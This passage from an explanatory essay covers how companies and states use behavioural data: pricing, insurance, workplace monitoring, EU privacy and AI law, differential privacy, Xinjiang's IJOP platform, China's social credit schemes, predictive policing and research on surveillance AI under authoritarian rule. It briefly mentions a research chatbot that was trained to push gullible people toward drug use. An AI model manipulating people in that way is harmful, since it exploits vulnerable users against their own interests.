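| Would pay up to $10 | 60 people | 40 people |
| Would pay up to $15 | 40 people | 60 people |
| Most profitable single price | $10 (profit $500) | $15 (profit $600) |
| Profit with personalised prices | $700 | $800 |
| Effect of personalised prices | 40 people pay $5 more | 40 more people can buy one |

In the first case, the shop's extra $200 comes from shoppers who would otherwise have paid less, while in the second it comes from people who would otherwise have gone without. Regulators therefore need to compare what each shopper paid with what they would have paid without the system, but the FTC's findings don't include that comparison.

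New York requires shops to disclose personalised pricing instead of banning it. Since November 2025, shops that use an algorithm and personal data to set a price have generally had to say so next to the price. Shoppers can therefore see that their data was used, but not whether their price is higher or lower than anyone else's.

### When records cost people something

The FTC's case against General Motors offers clearer evidence of harm. In January 2025, the agency alleged that GM had collected drivers' locations as often as every three seconds, along with records of hard braking and speeding, and sold the data without proper consent. Some went to consumer reporting agencies, and insurers used their reports to set premiums and refuse cover. GM later accepted an order that bans it from giving such data to these agencies for five years.

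Charging risky drivers more may be fair, since careful drivers may pay less. But a record of hard braking doesn't show whether the driver was careless or avoided hitting a child. The FTC also alleged that GM had misled drivers about the programme. Drivers who didn't know about the record had no reason to check it for mistakes before it affected their insurance.

Employers can also harm workers with records that never leave the workplace. The Associated Press' *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) describes the pharmacist Lannie Duong, whose employer timed her calls and appointments and questioned why she spent so long with each patient. Many of her patients had chronic diseases, and some needed interpreters. Duong says the pressure left her "almost completely hopeless". She took medical leave and says her employer ended her employment afterwards.

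One person's account doesn't establish that the monitoring caused her to lose her job, but it shows how a label can penalise good work. If an employer counts short appointments as productive, a pharmacist who waits for an interpreter looks slow. In the same article, Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, says that many employers use monitoring tools openly and involve staff in reviewing them.

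In 2020, the data protection authority in Hamburg, Germany, fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million because managers at a service centre had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. The managers combined these notes with performance records and used the resulting profiles in employment decisions. Staff found out when an error made the notes visible across the company for a few hours. The notes came largely from conversations, so they were not strictly behavioural data, but an employer could build similar profiles from keystrokes or location records.

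### Consent and purpose in Europe

The authority fined H&M under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which requires companies to have a legal basis for processing personal data. One such basis is consent, which people must give freely, for a specific purpose and with a clear idea of what they are agreeing to. Regulators seldom accept an employee's consent to monitoring, because someone who depends on an employer for income can't easily refuse.

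A company can instead rely on its "legitimate interests", but only if the processing is necessary and people's own interests and rights don't outweigh the company's. Under the purpose limitation rule, an organisation that collects data for one purpose also can't reuse them for an incompatible one unless it has consent or a specific law allows it.

Meta's programme raises both issues. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, told Paul and Sterling that using an employee's chat messages to train an AI model is incompatible with collecting them for communication at work. Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that European employees' data were not part of the tool's "primary purpose". This may affect the regulator's view of the programme, but the GDPR also applies to personal data that companies collect incidentally.

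Meta told staff it would separate the recordings from information identifying each employee, and that it therefore couldn't find or delete an individual's data. This is a weak defence if the recordings contain emails, because the text of an email can identify its sender without that information. The separation could then leave employees identifiable while making it harder for them to use their right to deletion.

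Regulators have enforced these rules against companies that analyse behaviour for advertising. In October 2024, the Irish regulator fined LinkedIn €310 million for analysing members' behaviour and targeting ads at them without a valid legal basis. LinkedIn had cited consent, legitimate interests and its contract with members, but the regulator rejected all three. However, a company can respond to such a decision by asking for consent more clearly and continue the same kind of advertising.

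In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI, subject to safeguards. This may make the rules easier for developers to satisfy. According to Paul and Sterling, workers in the US have few protections against employer surveillance.

### What the AI Act prohibits

The GDPR mainly regulates how organisations handle data. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act instead prohibits certain uses of AI, even if the organisation obtained the data lawfully. Four of its prohibitions, which took effect in February 2025, are directly relevant to behavioural data:

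| Practice | When the law prohibits it |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | A system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a choice that causes or is likely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting vulnerability | A system takes advantage of someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm |
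| Social scoring | An organisation scores people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, then treats them badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did |
| Emotion recognition | A system infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons |

Breaches of the first two prohibitions are hard to prove. Kuaishou's new recommender kept people in its app for about 17 extra seconds per hour, and a regulator would struggle to prove that this did significant harm to anyone. The case against the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained to encourage drug use is much stronger. But the chatbot targeted people who seemed gullible, and the law does not list gullibility as a vulnerability. A regulator might therefore have to rely on the rule against manipulation and show that the chatbot's techniques were manipulative or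 deceptive.

The ban on social scoring applies to companies as well as governments. It probably wouldn't stop a car insurer from using driving records, because how someone drives is closely related to their risk of a crash. Using the same records to reject someone for a flat would be harder to defend.

In its guidelines on the prohibitions, the Commission says the rule on emotions covers only systems that use biometric data, which can include typing rhythm. Software that infers an employee's stress from how they type could therefore be illegal, but this ban wouldn't cover software that infers it from the words they type. MCI recorded keystrokes, but Meta said the purpose was to teach agents to use computers, which the rule doesn't prohibit.

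The maximum fine for breaking these prohibitions is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed amendments that kept the four prohibitions and added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The amendments also postponed the main rules for many "high-risk" systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Those rules cover systems that monitor workers' performance or assign them tasks based on their behaviour, so employees will wait longer for safeguards such as human oversight.

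### What privacy tools leave unchanged

Companies often respond to concerns about behavioural data with technical protections. To see what these can do, it helps to write the aim of training as a sum:

θ* = arg max_θ Σᵢ R(θ; xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is person i's record, R is the reward, such as minutes watched, and θ* is the set of model settings that gives the highest total reward. Privacy tools change which records enter the sum, where computers process them or how much each record can affect the result, but they don't change R.

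An opt-out removes a person's record from the pooled data or stops a company from using it to personalise what they see. It gives people some control over sensitive information, and it works best when it is permanent and easy to find. Meta's pause lasted only 30 minutes, and a colleague's computer could still record messages from someone who had paused recording on their own. An opt-out doesn't protect a person from a model trained on other people's data. If most people who watch videos late at night keep watching when the app plays the next one automatically, developers can discover this without any particular person's data and use it on everyone who watches late at night.

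On-device training keeps the raw records on people's own phones or computers. Each device calculates how the model should change to fit its user's behaviour and sends only that update to the company, which averages it with updates from other devices. The company then doesn't need a central database of everyone's keystrokes, like the one exposed at Meta. The updates can still reveal something about the underlying records, so developers often encrypt them in a way that lets the company see only the total. But a company can still use on-device training to build a feed that maximises viewing time.

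Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a person from the results of an analysis. Developers add random noise so that the results would be almost as likely if that person's data were missing or different. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

M is the analysis including its noise, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose an employer wants to know how many of its 1,000 staff look at job adverts during working hours. Each computer has a 75% chance of reporting the truth and a 25% chance of reporting the opposite. A "yes" is then at most three times as likely from someone who looks at job adverts as from someone who doesn't, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If 200 people look at them, the employer should receive about 200 × 0.75 + 800 × 0.25 = 350 "yes" reports. It can work backwards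 from that total to estimate that 20% of staff are looking, without knowing for certain who they are.

The protection weakens if the employer keeps asking. If it asks every week and adds fresh noise each time, ε could reach about 57 after a year, which guarantees almost no privacy. Even a single round gives the employer information about its staff as a group, which it could use to improve their pay or to make leaving harder. Differential privacy also lets a company learn patterns that thousands of people share, like the ones Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model used to choose persuasive replies.

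## What documents show about state surveillance

A government that misreads someone's behaviour can imprison them, while a company may show them the wrong advert or charge them too much. Governments rarely explain how their surveillance works, so researchers reconstruct it from leaked files, purchasing documents, software and official announcements. These sources support different conclusions. A tender shows what an agency wanted to buy, while a list of detainees shows what officials did. To understand a system, researchers need to know what it records, how it labels the records, who acts on the labels and what happens to the people concerned.

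### The Xinjiang policing platform

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China. From late 2016, the authorities there detained many of them in "political education" camps, up to a million by some estimates. Police chose many of their targets with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which collects data about residents and tells officers whom to investigate. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the officers' mobile app and had a German security company reverse-engineer it for the report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

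The platform tracked phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitored electricity use and parcel deliveries. Officers typed in further details, such as people's height, blood type and the colour of their car. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including anyone who:

- used an "abnormal" amount of electricity
- seldom used the front door and didn't socialise with neighbours
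- had stopped using a smartphone
- collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm"
- failed to join in activities that the local government or the Communist Party organised.

It also marked 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide what people do online.

The platform then sent "investigative missions" to officers' phones. If someone had stayed abroad "too long", for example, an officer had to question that person or their relatives. If the officer questioned the traveller directly, they also had to check the traveller's phone for unusual software. The officer then reported whether the traveller's activities abroad seemed suspicious.

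Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, all of whom IJOP had apparently flagged. Officials detained one woman, "Ms. T", for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. When Human Rights Watch rang the number, Ms. T's sister answered and said she had heard that Ms. T was now working in a factory and could go home only at weekends.

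Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions on the list. They detained around four in five of these people because of a relative, and the rest because they had downloaded or shared banned material. Officials did not accuse any of them of committing or planning violence.

According to classified police bulletins published by ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, IJOP produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people in one week of June 2017. Officials detained two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to camps and arresting another 706. Police put 2,096 more under preventative surveillance, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*. The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication" and said the camps were vocational centres that had ended terrorist attacks. Experts who examined the documents for ICIJ judged them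 authentic.

The two-thirds figure doesn't measure the platform's accuracy. The authorities told officials to detain people unless they could rule out suspicion, and no court appears to have reviewed the decisions. Detainees also can't show that they would have been harmless if left alone, so the platform's false positives would never appear in its data.

### A reward label with the sign reversed

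Kuaishou's engineers attach a +1 label to the video views they want more of, and IJOP's designers in effect attached a −1 label to avoiding the front door. Both rules turn ambiguous behaviour into a judgement. A long view may mean interest or a phone left on a table, and someone may use the back door because it is closer to the bus stop. Kuaishou's recommender uses its label to determine what to encourage, whereas officers used IJOP's to determine what to suppress.

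The comparison is limited because nobody has shown that IJOP trained a model on these labels. Much of what Human Rights Watch found consisted of simple rules, such as "if the driver isn't the registered owner of the car, investigate". Its researchers never logged in to the app and could not examine the central system. James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor whom ICIJ consulted, describes IJOP as machine learning that replaces human judgement. The code that researchers have examined instead supports the view that IJOP used simple rules, which were enough to do great harm.

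The rules also penalised attempts to escape them by treating people as more suspicious if they gave up their smartphone or repeatedly switched it off. Keeping quiet did not protect people either, because the app flagged those who did not take part in official activities. This is the combination of silence and conformity that Penney describes, although the app's code shows only what officials demanded, not how residents responded.

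The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. An official interviewed by Human Rights Watch in 2019 described how officers coped with this pressure. When superiors set quotas for arrests, officers detained people for arguing, drinking or being lazy, and called them extremists. Later, when there were too many alerts to investigate properly, they asked leading questions such as "you were working the fields?" and recorded the convenient answer. This is reward hacking by people instead of a model, and it filled the database with false information, some incriminating and some exonerating.

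Officials soon also used IJOP to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose "politically reliable" people to send to factories elsewhere in China. The state-owned company behind the platform also won a January 2020 contract, worth nearly $43 million, to build an IJOP system in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, another region with a large Muslim minority. The contract doesn't show how the police there have used the system.

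### The citizen score that does not exist

China's "social credit" is a loose collection of schemes, most of which don't use scores and mainly enforce economic rules, according to The China Story's *Is China’s Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*. Many people outside China wrongly believe that its government gives every citizen a single score that rises and falls with their behaviour. The mistake also appears in research. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, list social credit among AI systems for mass surveillance and describe it as "behavioral scoring".

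Three separate things share the name:

| | What officials record | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Court blacklist | Failure to obey a court order, such as an order to repay a debt | A ban on travelling by plane or high-speed train |
| Company regulation | Breaches of tax, customs, environmental and other rules | More inspections, or exclusion from public contracts |
| Local pilots | Anything from quarrels with neighbours to letting off fireworks | Rewards and, in the early schemes, penalties |

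The court blacklist directly affects the most people, with about nine million names. Courts have blacklisted companies over unpaid fines of just 500 yuan (about $70) and banned their executives from flying. But a listing is triggered by a court order rather than a prediction based on someone's shopping or friendships.

The local pilots came closest to the popular image of social credit. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System* examines a 2019 scheme in a city of a million people, with 124 rules that rewarded behaviour and 265 that punished it. About two-thirds of the offences were already against the law or regulations, while the others extended the local government's power into moral and social life. The scheme monitored government employees more closely than ordinary citizens, as IJOP's app did with police.

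China's local social credit schemes were less automated than is commonly believed, and in some places volunteers awarded the points. Chinese legal scholars objected that eating on the underground had nothing to do with creditworthiness, and in 2019 the central government said that local points could bring rewards but not penalties. In late 2020 it also restricted blacklists to serious violations. Rongcheng, the best-known pilot, made its scheme voluntary, and German journalists who visited in 2024 found that nobody cared about the points any more.

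A private company built the score that relied most on behavioural data. In 2015, Alibaba's financial arm launched Sesame Credit, which used shopping habits to judge whether people without a credit history would repay a loan. An executive suggested that someone who bought nappies might seem more trustworthy than someone who bought beer. Friends' scores made up 5% of a user's score. In 2017, China's central bank refused to license Sesame Credit for official credit scoring, partly because Alibaba was acting as shop, lender and assessor. It still exists as a voluntary scheme with little influence.

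The Chinese government still wants to expand social credit, but its plans are clearest for companies. Beijing Review describes a March 2025 guideline that calls for a system "covering all types of entities", but Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) reports that there was still no comprehensive social score after the guideline's release. In April 2026, the government published a plan to combine companies' separate ratings into one evaluation, and new rules took effect that let companies apply to have their records cleared. The law firm CMS says that no such unified rating existed at that point, and that there had been no news of the draft social credit law since its publication in 2022.

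### Language models in Chinese censorship, policing and courts

Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party’s AI*, describe how Chinese authorities and companies use newer AI systems, especially language models. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute published the report in December 2025 with funding from the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group. It covers a wide range of uses, but the evidence for them varies:

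| Use | Evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that censor sensitive images | The institute's own tests with 200 images | Observed behaviour |
| Software that assesses criminal suspects in Shanghai | Two academics with inside access | Observed use |
| Analysis of suspects' movements with DeepSeek in Weiyuan County | A social media post by the police | An official claim |
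| Alarms when crowds gather in Zhangjiang, Shanghai | A tender from 2023 | A plan to buy |
| Monitoring of opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean | A university laboratory's stated goals | A research plan |

Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that agencies and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate, and that some of the capabilities may be "marketing and propaganda". The institute's summary in The Strategist, *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025), leaves out this warning.

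The strongest evidence about courts concerns Shanghai's "206 System", built by the company iFlyTek. It combines records from police, prosecutors and courts and helps officials decide whom to arrest, release or keep under surveillance at home. Academics who used data from 2018 to 2021 found that it considered more than 50 variables, including the suspect's job, assets and credit history as well as the severity of the alleged crime and whether the suspect had admitted guilt. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation without fully disclosing the data, the algorithm or its accuracy, so a poor defendant couldn't tell whether poverty had counted against them.

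Shanghai's prosecutors have since added language models that recommend charges and sentences. If the model recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to give reasons and complete an approval form. Ryan and colleagues give two examples of this rule, both involving prosecutors who want to be more lenient than the model recommends. If harsher decisions don't require the same paperwork, the rule will tend to make punishments more severe. Even if they do, the extra work gives busy prosecutors a reason to agree with the model.

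In online censorship, AI does most of the screening, but people still make the political judgements. Tencent says its moderation system gives users risk scores based on their behaviour and imposes heavier penalties on repeat offenders. Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 job adverts for human reviewers. Employers wanted "political acumen" and typically paid between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month ($420 to $840). Reviewers often have to report the software's mistakes, which gives engineers training labels to improve it. Through those labels, reviewers' sense of what the Party would disapprove of can affect millions of posts.

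Minority languages are harder to monitor because commercial models handle them poorly. A laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is developing models for four of them, and aims to build a "prevention and control platform" for public opinion. The state funds the laboratory, so its website is good evidence of the government's intentions, but it doesn't show that such a platform is in use. Companies were still advertising in 2025 for reviewers who could read Uyghur and Tibetan, which suggests that software couldn't yet monitor these languages without human help.

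The report's clearest example of consequences for protesters involves older technology. After the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, police used cameras and phone data to trace people, including some who had covered their faces, and warned them at home not to protest again. Documents can't show whether such surveillance reduces unrest overall, because that is a statistical question.

### Applying the same test to democracies

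Sania and colleagues compare IJOP with systems in Russia, Israel, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. They expected large differences between democracies and autocracies, but found many of the same weaknesses in both. Governments reused administrative data for policing, rules left gaps, and staff ignored procedures that were supposed to keep humans in control. The comparison shows that democracies can build systems with these flaws, but not how common the flaws are, because the researchers selected only six systems, all already classified as tools for surveillance, predictive policing or information control.

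The consequences of a wrong label also differ greatly. In the Dutch example, Amsterdam's Slimme Check, a wrong label could lead to an intrusive investigation, but not to a year in a camp. The system scored welfare applications to help decide which ones staff should investigate for errors or fraud. The city tested it for bias, ran a pilot in 2023 and abandoned it when the pilot produced biased results and no clear improvement over caseworkers.

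American predictive policing has a poor record. Chicago police used arrests and other police records to list people they considered likely to be involved in shootings. RAND researchers found that people on an early version of the list, which had 426 names, were no less likely to become victims than similar people who weren't on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The city dropped the programme in 2019.

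Other software predicts where crimes will happen rather than who will be involved. In 2023, the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica had made for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. A patrol could make a correct prediction look wrong by deterring the crime, but Plainfield's police said they had hardly used the predictions.

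In January 2026, the technology news site 404 Media described ELITE, an app that the company Palantir built for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people. The app shows possible targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score for how likely they are to live at a given address. Some addresses come from the federal health department. 404 Media drew on a user guide and an official's sworn testimony, which are evidence that the app was actually used, not just that a contract existed.

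| System | What it records | What the label means | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJOP, Xinjiang | Movements, phone use, electricity use, religious practice | This person is suspicious | Police and local officials |
| 206 System, Shanghai | Alleged crime, job, assets, credit history | This suspect is a danger to society | Prosecutors and judges |
| Chicago's list | Arrests and other police records | This person may be involved in a shooting | Police |
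| ELITE, United States | Addresses from government and other sources | This person probably lives here | Immigration officers |

ELITE's score doesn't rate people's behaviour, so ELITE resembles IJOP less than its map and personal files might suggest. But ELITE uses information from a health agency in a way that patients would hardly expect. If people avoid clinics as a result, they could suffer even if no officer ever looks them up.

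Sania and colleagues argue that fragmented systems can be as dangerous as centralised ones because nobody is clearly responsible for them. One of their six cases is Flock Safety's network of number-plate cameras. Local police forces run the cameras but can let other forces search the records. In 2025, 404 Media reported that local officers had searched the network on behalf of federal immigration agents, and that a Texas sheriff's office had used it to look for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff's office said it was worried about her safety. A town that buys cameras to find stolen cars may not realise that it is also supplying data for searches like these.

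### How commercial data reaches a state

A phone's location can pass from an ordinary app to a government agency without anyone asking a judge:

1. Someone opens a weather app, which sends their location and the phone's advertising number to an online auction for advertising space.
2. Many companies receive these details so that they can bid, including some that keep the data whether or not they win.
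3. A data broker combines the records into a history of each phone's movements and sells access.
4. An agency draws a box on a map, finds the phones that were inside it and follows them to where they spend the night.

Location records can identify a person without including a name. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95% of people in a dataset of 1.5 million. The address where a phone spends every night usually narrows its user down to a household.

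US agencies have bought location data for years. Documents that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained show that US Customs and Border Protection received about 113,000 location points from one part of the south-west in three days of 2018. That same year, the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. In a 2021 memo, the Defense Intelligence Agency said it did not think the ruling applied to data that anyone could buy. Under that interpretation, an agency can buy location data without the warrant it would generally need to demand similar data from a phone company.

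ICE further expanded its surveillance capability in 2025 by buying access to Webloc, a tool that can search for phones in a chosen neighbourhood and trace where they go. In January 2026, it asked companies what advertising and location data they could provide for investigations, though this request shows only that it was interested in acquiring more. In 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that ICE and two other agencies had broken privacy rules when using commercial location data.

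The Chinese state can require businesses to hand over data. In Xinjiang, second-hand car markets check the identity cards of buyers and sellers and send the details to the traffic police, and Human Rights Watch found that IJOP connects to these records. Companies also volunteer information. Baidu, which sells content moderation software, says it has worked with the police on more than 100 criminal cases, mostly involving fraud and cybercrime. Catching fraudsters is a reasonable aim, but Baidu could report political posts to the police in the same way.

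Democratic governments can also compel companies to hand over data, usually with a court order that the company can challenge. Governments that buy the data avoid this check, because the seller has no reason to object. Limiting what companies collect would therefore protect people from governments as well as advertisers.

### What people in China say about social credit

In 2018, the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users and found that 80% approved of social credit and only 1% disapproved. Many of them probably had commercial schemes in mind, because most used one, such as Sesame Credit, while only 7% said they belonged to a scheme run by their local government. Commercial schemes offer benefits such as waiving the deposit on a rented bicycle, so people who approve of them may not approve of government blacklists.

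Some people may also support the system because they don't know about its political uses. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, ran an experiment with 750 students in three regions. Support fell significantly among students who read that the government could use social credit for repression. Reading that it helps maintain order did not increase support, perhaps because state media had already told students this. Students aren't typical of the population, but random assignment makes it likely that the information caused the fall.

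Stated support may also have fallen because reading criticism in a survey signalled to students that it was safe to express doubts they already had. But a reminder of repression could have made some of them more cautious, in which case support actually fell by more than the researchers measured.

Researchers can use a list experiment to reduce the pressure to give safe answers. Suppose they show 1,000 people three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. Another 1,000 people see the same three statements plus "I support the Communist Party". If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, the difference of 0.6 implies that 60% support the Party. In most cases, nobody can tell from a person's answer whether that person supports the Party.

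Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) ran list experiments in China. More than 90% of people expressed support for the Party when asked directly, but the estimate from the list experiments was between 50% and 70%. They consider even that an upper limit, because some people may not trust the method to protect them. The gap is a strong reason not to treat high approval in a direct survey as proof of consent, though it can't be subtracted from Kostka's 80%, since people may feel freer to criticise a credit scheme than the Party.

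## Whether surveillance AI strengthens authoritarian rule

Leaked files and purchasing records show that governments use surveillance technology, but not whether it helps them stay in power. Researchers have studied that question statistically, mostly with data from China. Some find that facial recognition helps police contain unrest. Others argue that repression makes the data used to train surveillance systems less reliable, because frightened people stop revealing what they think.

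### Unrest and police purchases

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest and whether the technology then curbs unrest. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were demands, such as for a policy change, and threats, such as to boycott something.

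The team then searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other public security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. A 2018 contract from a police department in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of surveillance AI were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it. The same agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police forces hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

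Something else could explain both the unrest and the purchases. A fast-growing city, for example, might have more disputes and a bigger police budget. The team therefore used weather to predict unrest, because a thunderstorm may keep protesters at home but gives the police no separate reason to buy facial recognition. An algorithm selected the best predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations. Weather alone predicted unrest poorly, so the researchers combined it with whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China on the same day. Purchases again rose after the unrest that this method predicted, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

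### The same weather, less unrest

Testing whether the technology works is harder. Police buy it where they have had trouble, so places with a lot of it may have more unrest even if it is effective. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether the same unrest-prone conditions led to less unrest where police already owned more of the technology. In simplified form, their model is

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (weather × AI) + other factors

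Here "AI" is the amount of facial recognition the police had bought by the previous quarter, and "weather" is the unrest that the weather method predicts. A negative c means the technology weakens the link between weather conditions and unrest.

| Technology | Effect of unrest-prone weather with an average amount | Effect with one standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 0.92 | 0.69 |
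| Police facial recognition and cameras together | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Facial recognition bought by other agencies | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The extra police technology cut the effect by a quarter, so conditions that would otherwise have produced eight more episodes produced six. Facial recognition combined with cameras cut it by more than half, while cameras alone had no clear effect. The last row, which covers purchases by hospitals and schools, shows only a small difference that could be due to chance. A well-run local government might buy more AI of every kind and also have fewer protests, but if that explained the result, purchases by hospitals and schools should also have predicted fewer protests.

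The evidence for an effect of police facial recognition on its own is not very strong, because the result missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in two of the four versions of the estimate. Even if the weather is random, police purchases of the technology are not, and forces that buy a lot of it may also have better informers or quicker response teams. Controlling for police hiring left the result nearly unchanged, which makes this explanation less likely without ruling it out. The method also relies partly on unrest elsewhere, so a force that was good at stopping copycat protests for other reasons could appear to owe its success to AI.

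Another problem is that the data come from news reports. If police with better technology also prevented reporting, unrest would appear to fall more than it did. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted local unrest, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are.

Even if the estimates are right, fewer local disturbances don't necessarily mean the government is more secure, because many disputes over wages or land pose no threat to the Communist Party. Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI provides part of the state's capacity for coercion, but they say they don't believe China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

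### What companies gain from police data

The second half of *AI-tocracy* tests whether repression also helps the AI industry. It tracks companies that won their first police contract in a place with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, these companies had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these were for commercial customers, such as shops. Companies that won contracts had not been growing faster beforehand.

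These companies were also three times as likely to begin exporting, but only about 1% of the companies with such contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021. The software figures count registered products and upgrades, and the researchers acknowledge that most were small improvements.

Police contracts can give companies data as well as money. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, separated the effects of the two by measuring how much surveillance video each police agency could collect. Companies with contracts from data-rich agencies went on to develop substantially more commercial AI software than companies with contracts from data-scarce ones. People who walked past a police camera therefore probably helped to improve products for shops and offices, much as people who watch videos help to train a recommender, but the people on camera had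 even less chance to opt out.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, and more so in years of domestic unrest. Their purchases of other advanced technologies, such as robots, showed no such pattern.

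In the same data, strong democracies averaged 18.2 import deals each, compared with 8.5 for the other countries, so the study doesn't show that autocracies buy most of the world's surveillance AI. It claims that surveillance makes up an unusually large share of what autocracies and weak democracies import. Their purchases from China during unrest also coincided with a decline in democratic institutions, but the purchases may not have caused it, because a government that is dismantling those institutions may buy cameras as part of the same plan.

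### Arrests instead of benefits

Surveillance could also change how a government treats people who never protest. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts from the problem that dictators don't know who their real opponents are, so they may try to prevent an uprising by offering benefits to everyone. If surveillance identifies the opponents, dictators can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

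For example, a district of 100,000 people might contain 100 who would organise an uprising. If the government can't identify them, it might pay every resident 1,000 yuan a year, at a total cost of 100 million yuan. If surveillance reveals the 100 organisers, and imprisoning each one costs 100,000 yuan a year, the government can imprison them all for 10 million yuan a year and cancel the payments. The other 99,900 residents then each lose 1,000 yuan a year, although the police have no interest in them.

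Xu tested the theory with a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in places where surveillance expanded with changes elsewhere over the same period. According to *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, Xu found that surveillance led to more targeted repression, which made it cheaper for the dictator to buy people's support. The comparison works only if the places would otherwise have changed in similar ways. If officials installed surveillance where they were already planning arrests, the results would exaggerate its effect.

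The theory also assumes that surveillance shows the government what people really think. Research on censorship suggests that this is often untrue.

### The authoritarian data problem

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression makes AI worse at repression, because people who fear punishment hide their views and their behaviour then contains less information for AI to learn from. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem".

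Suppose 200 of every 10,000 posts on a social network openly criticise the government. After a series of arrests, only 20 do. The other critics say nothing, use puns or post praise they don't mean. A censorship model trained on the new posts has a tenth as many clear examples of criticism, and it counts some of the insincere praise as support. If a disaster then makes people angry enough to speak openly, the model has to recognise language that was rare in its training data.

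*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes Yang's test of this idea. Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a Chinese social media company's own censorship model, which scores how politically sensitive a post is. Yang found that censorship became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. Adding more data from the same censored environment made little difference.

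Data from freer countries helped much more. Accuracy improved significantly when Yang added posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter. People who criticise the Chinese government from abroad may therefore be helping its censors recognise criticism at home. Yang and Roberts (2023) warn in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data also flow the other way, so censorship and propaganda affect AI made in democracies. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), Yang gives the example of Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia with government backing. It has more than 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. Yang also reports that ChatGPT praised Mao Zedong more when asked in Chinese than in English.

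Foreign data can't replace everything that censorship removes. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026) points out that people on Weibo use coded expressions that are uncommon on Western platforms. He also cites research in which added data did not make up for bias in the original data. This is compatible with Yang's result because foreign posts can improve a model without making it as good as one trained on what people in China would freely say. Newer language models may narrow the gap, because they learn from text from many countries before anyone adapts them for censorship.

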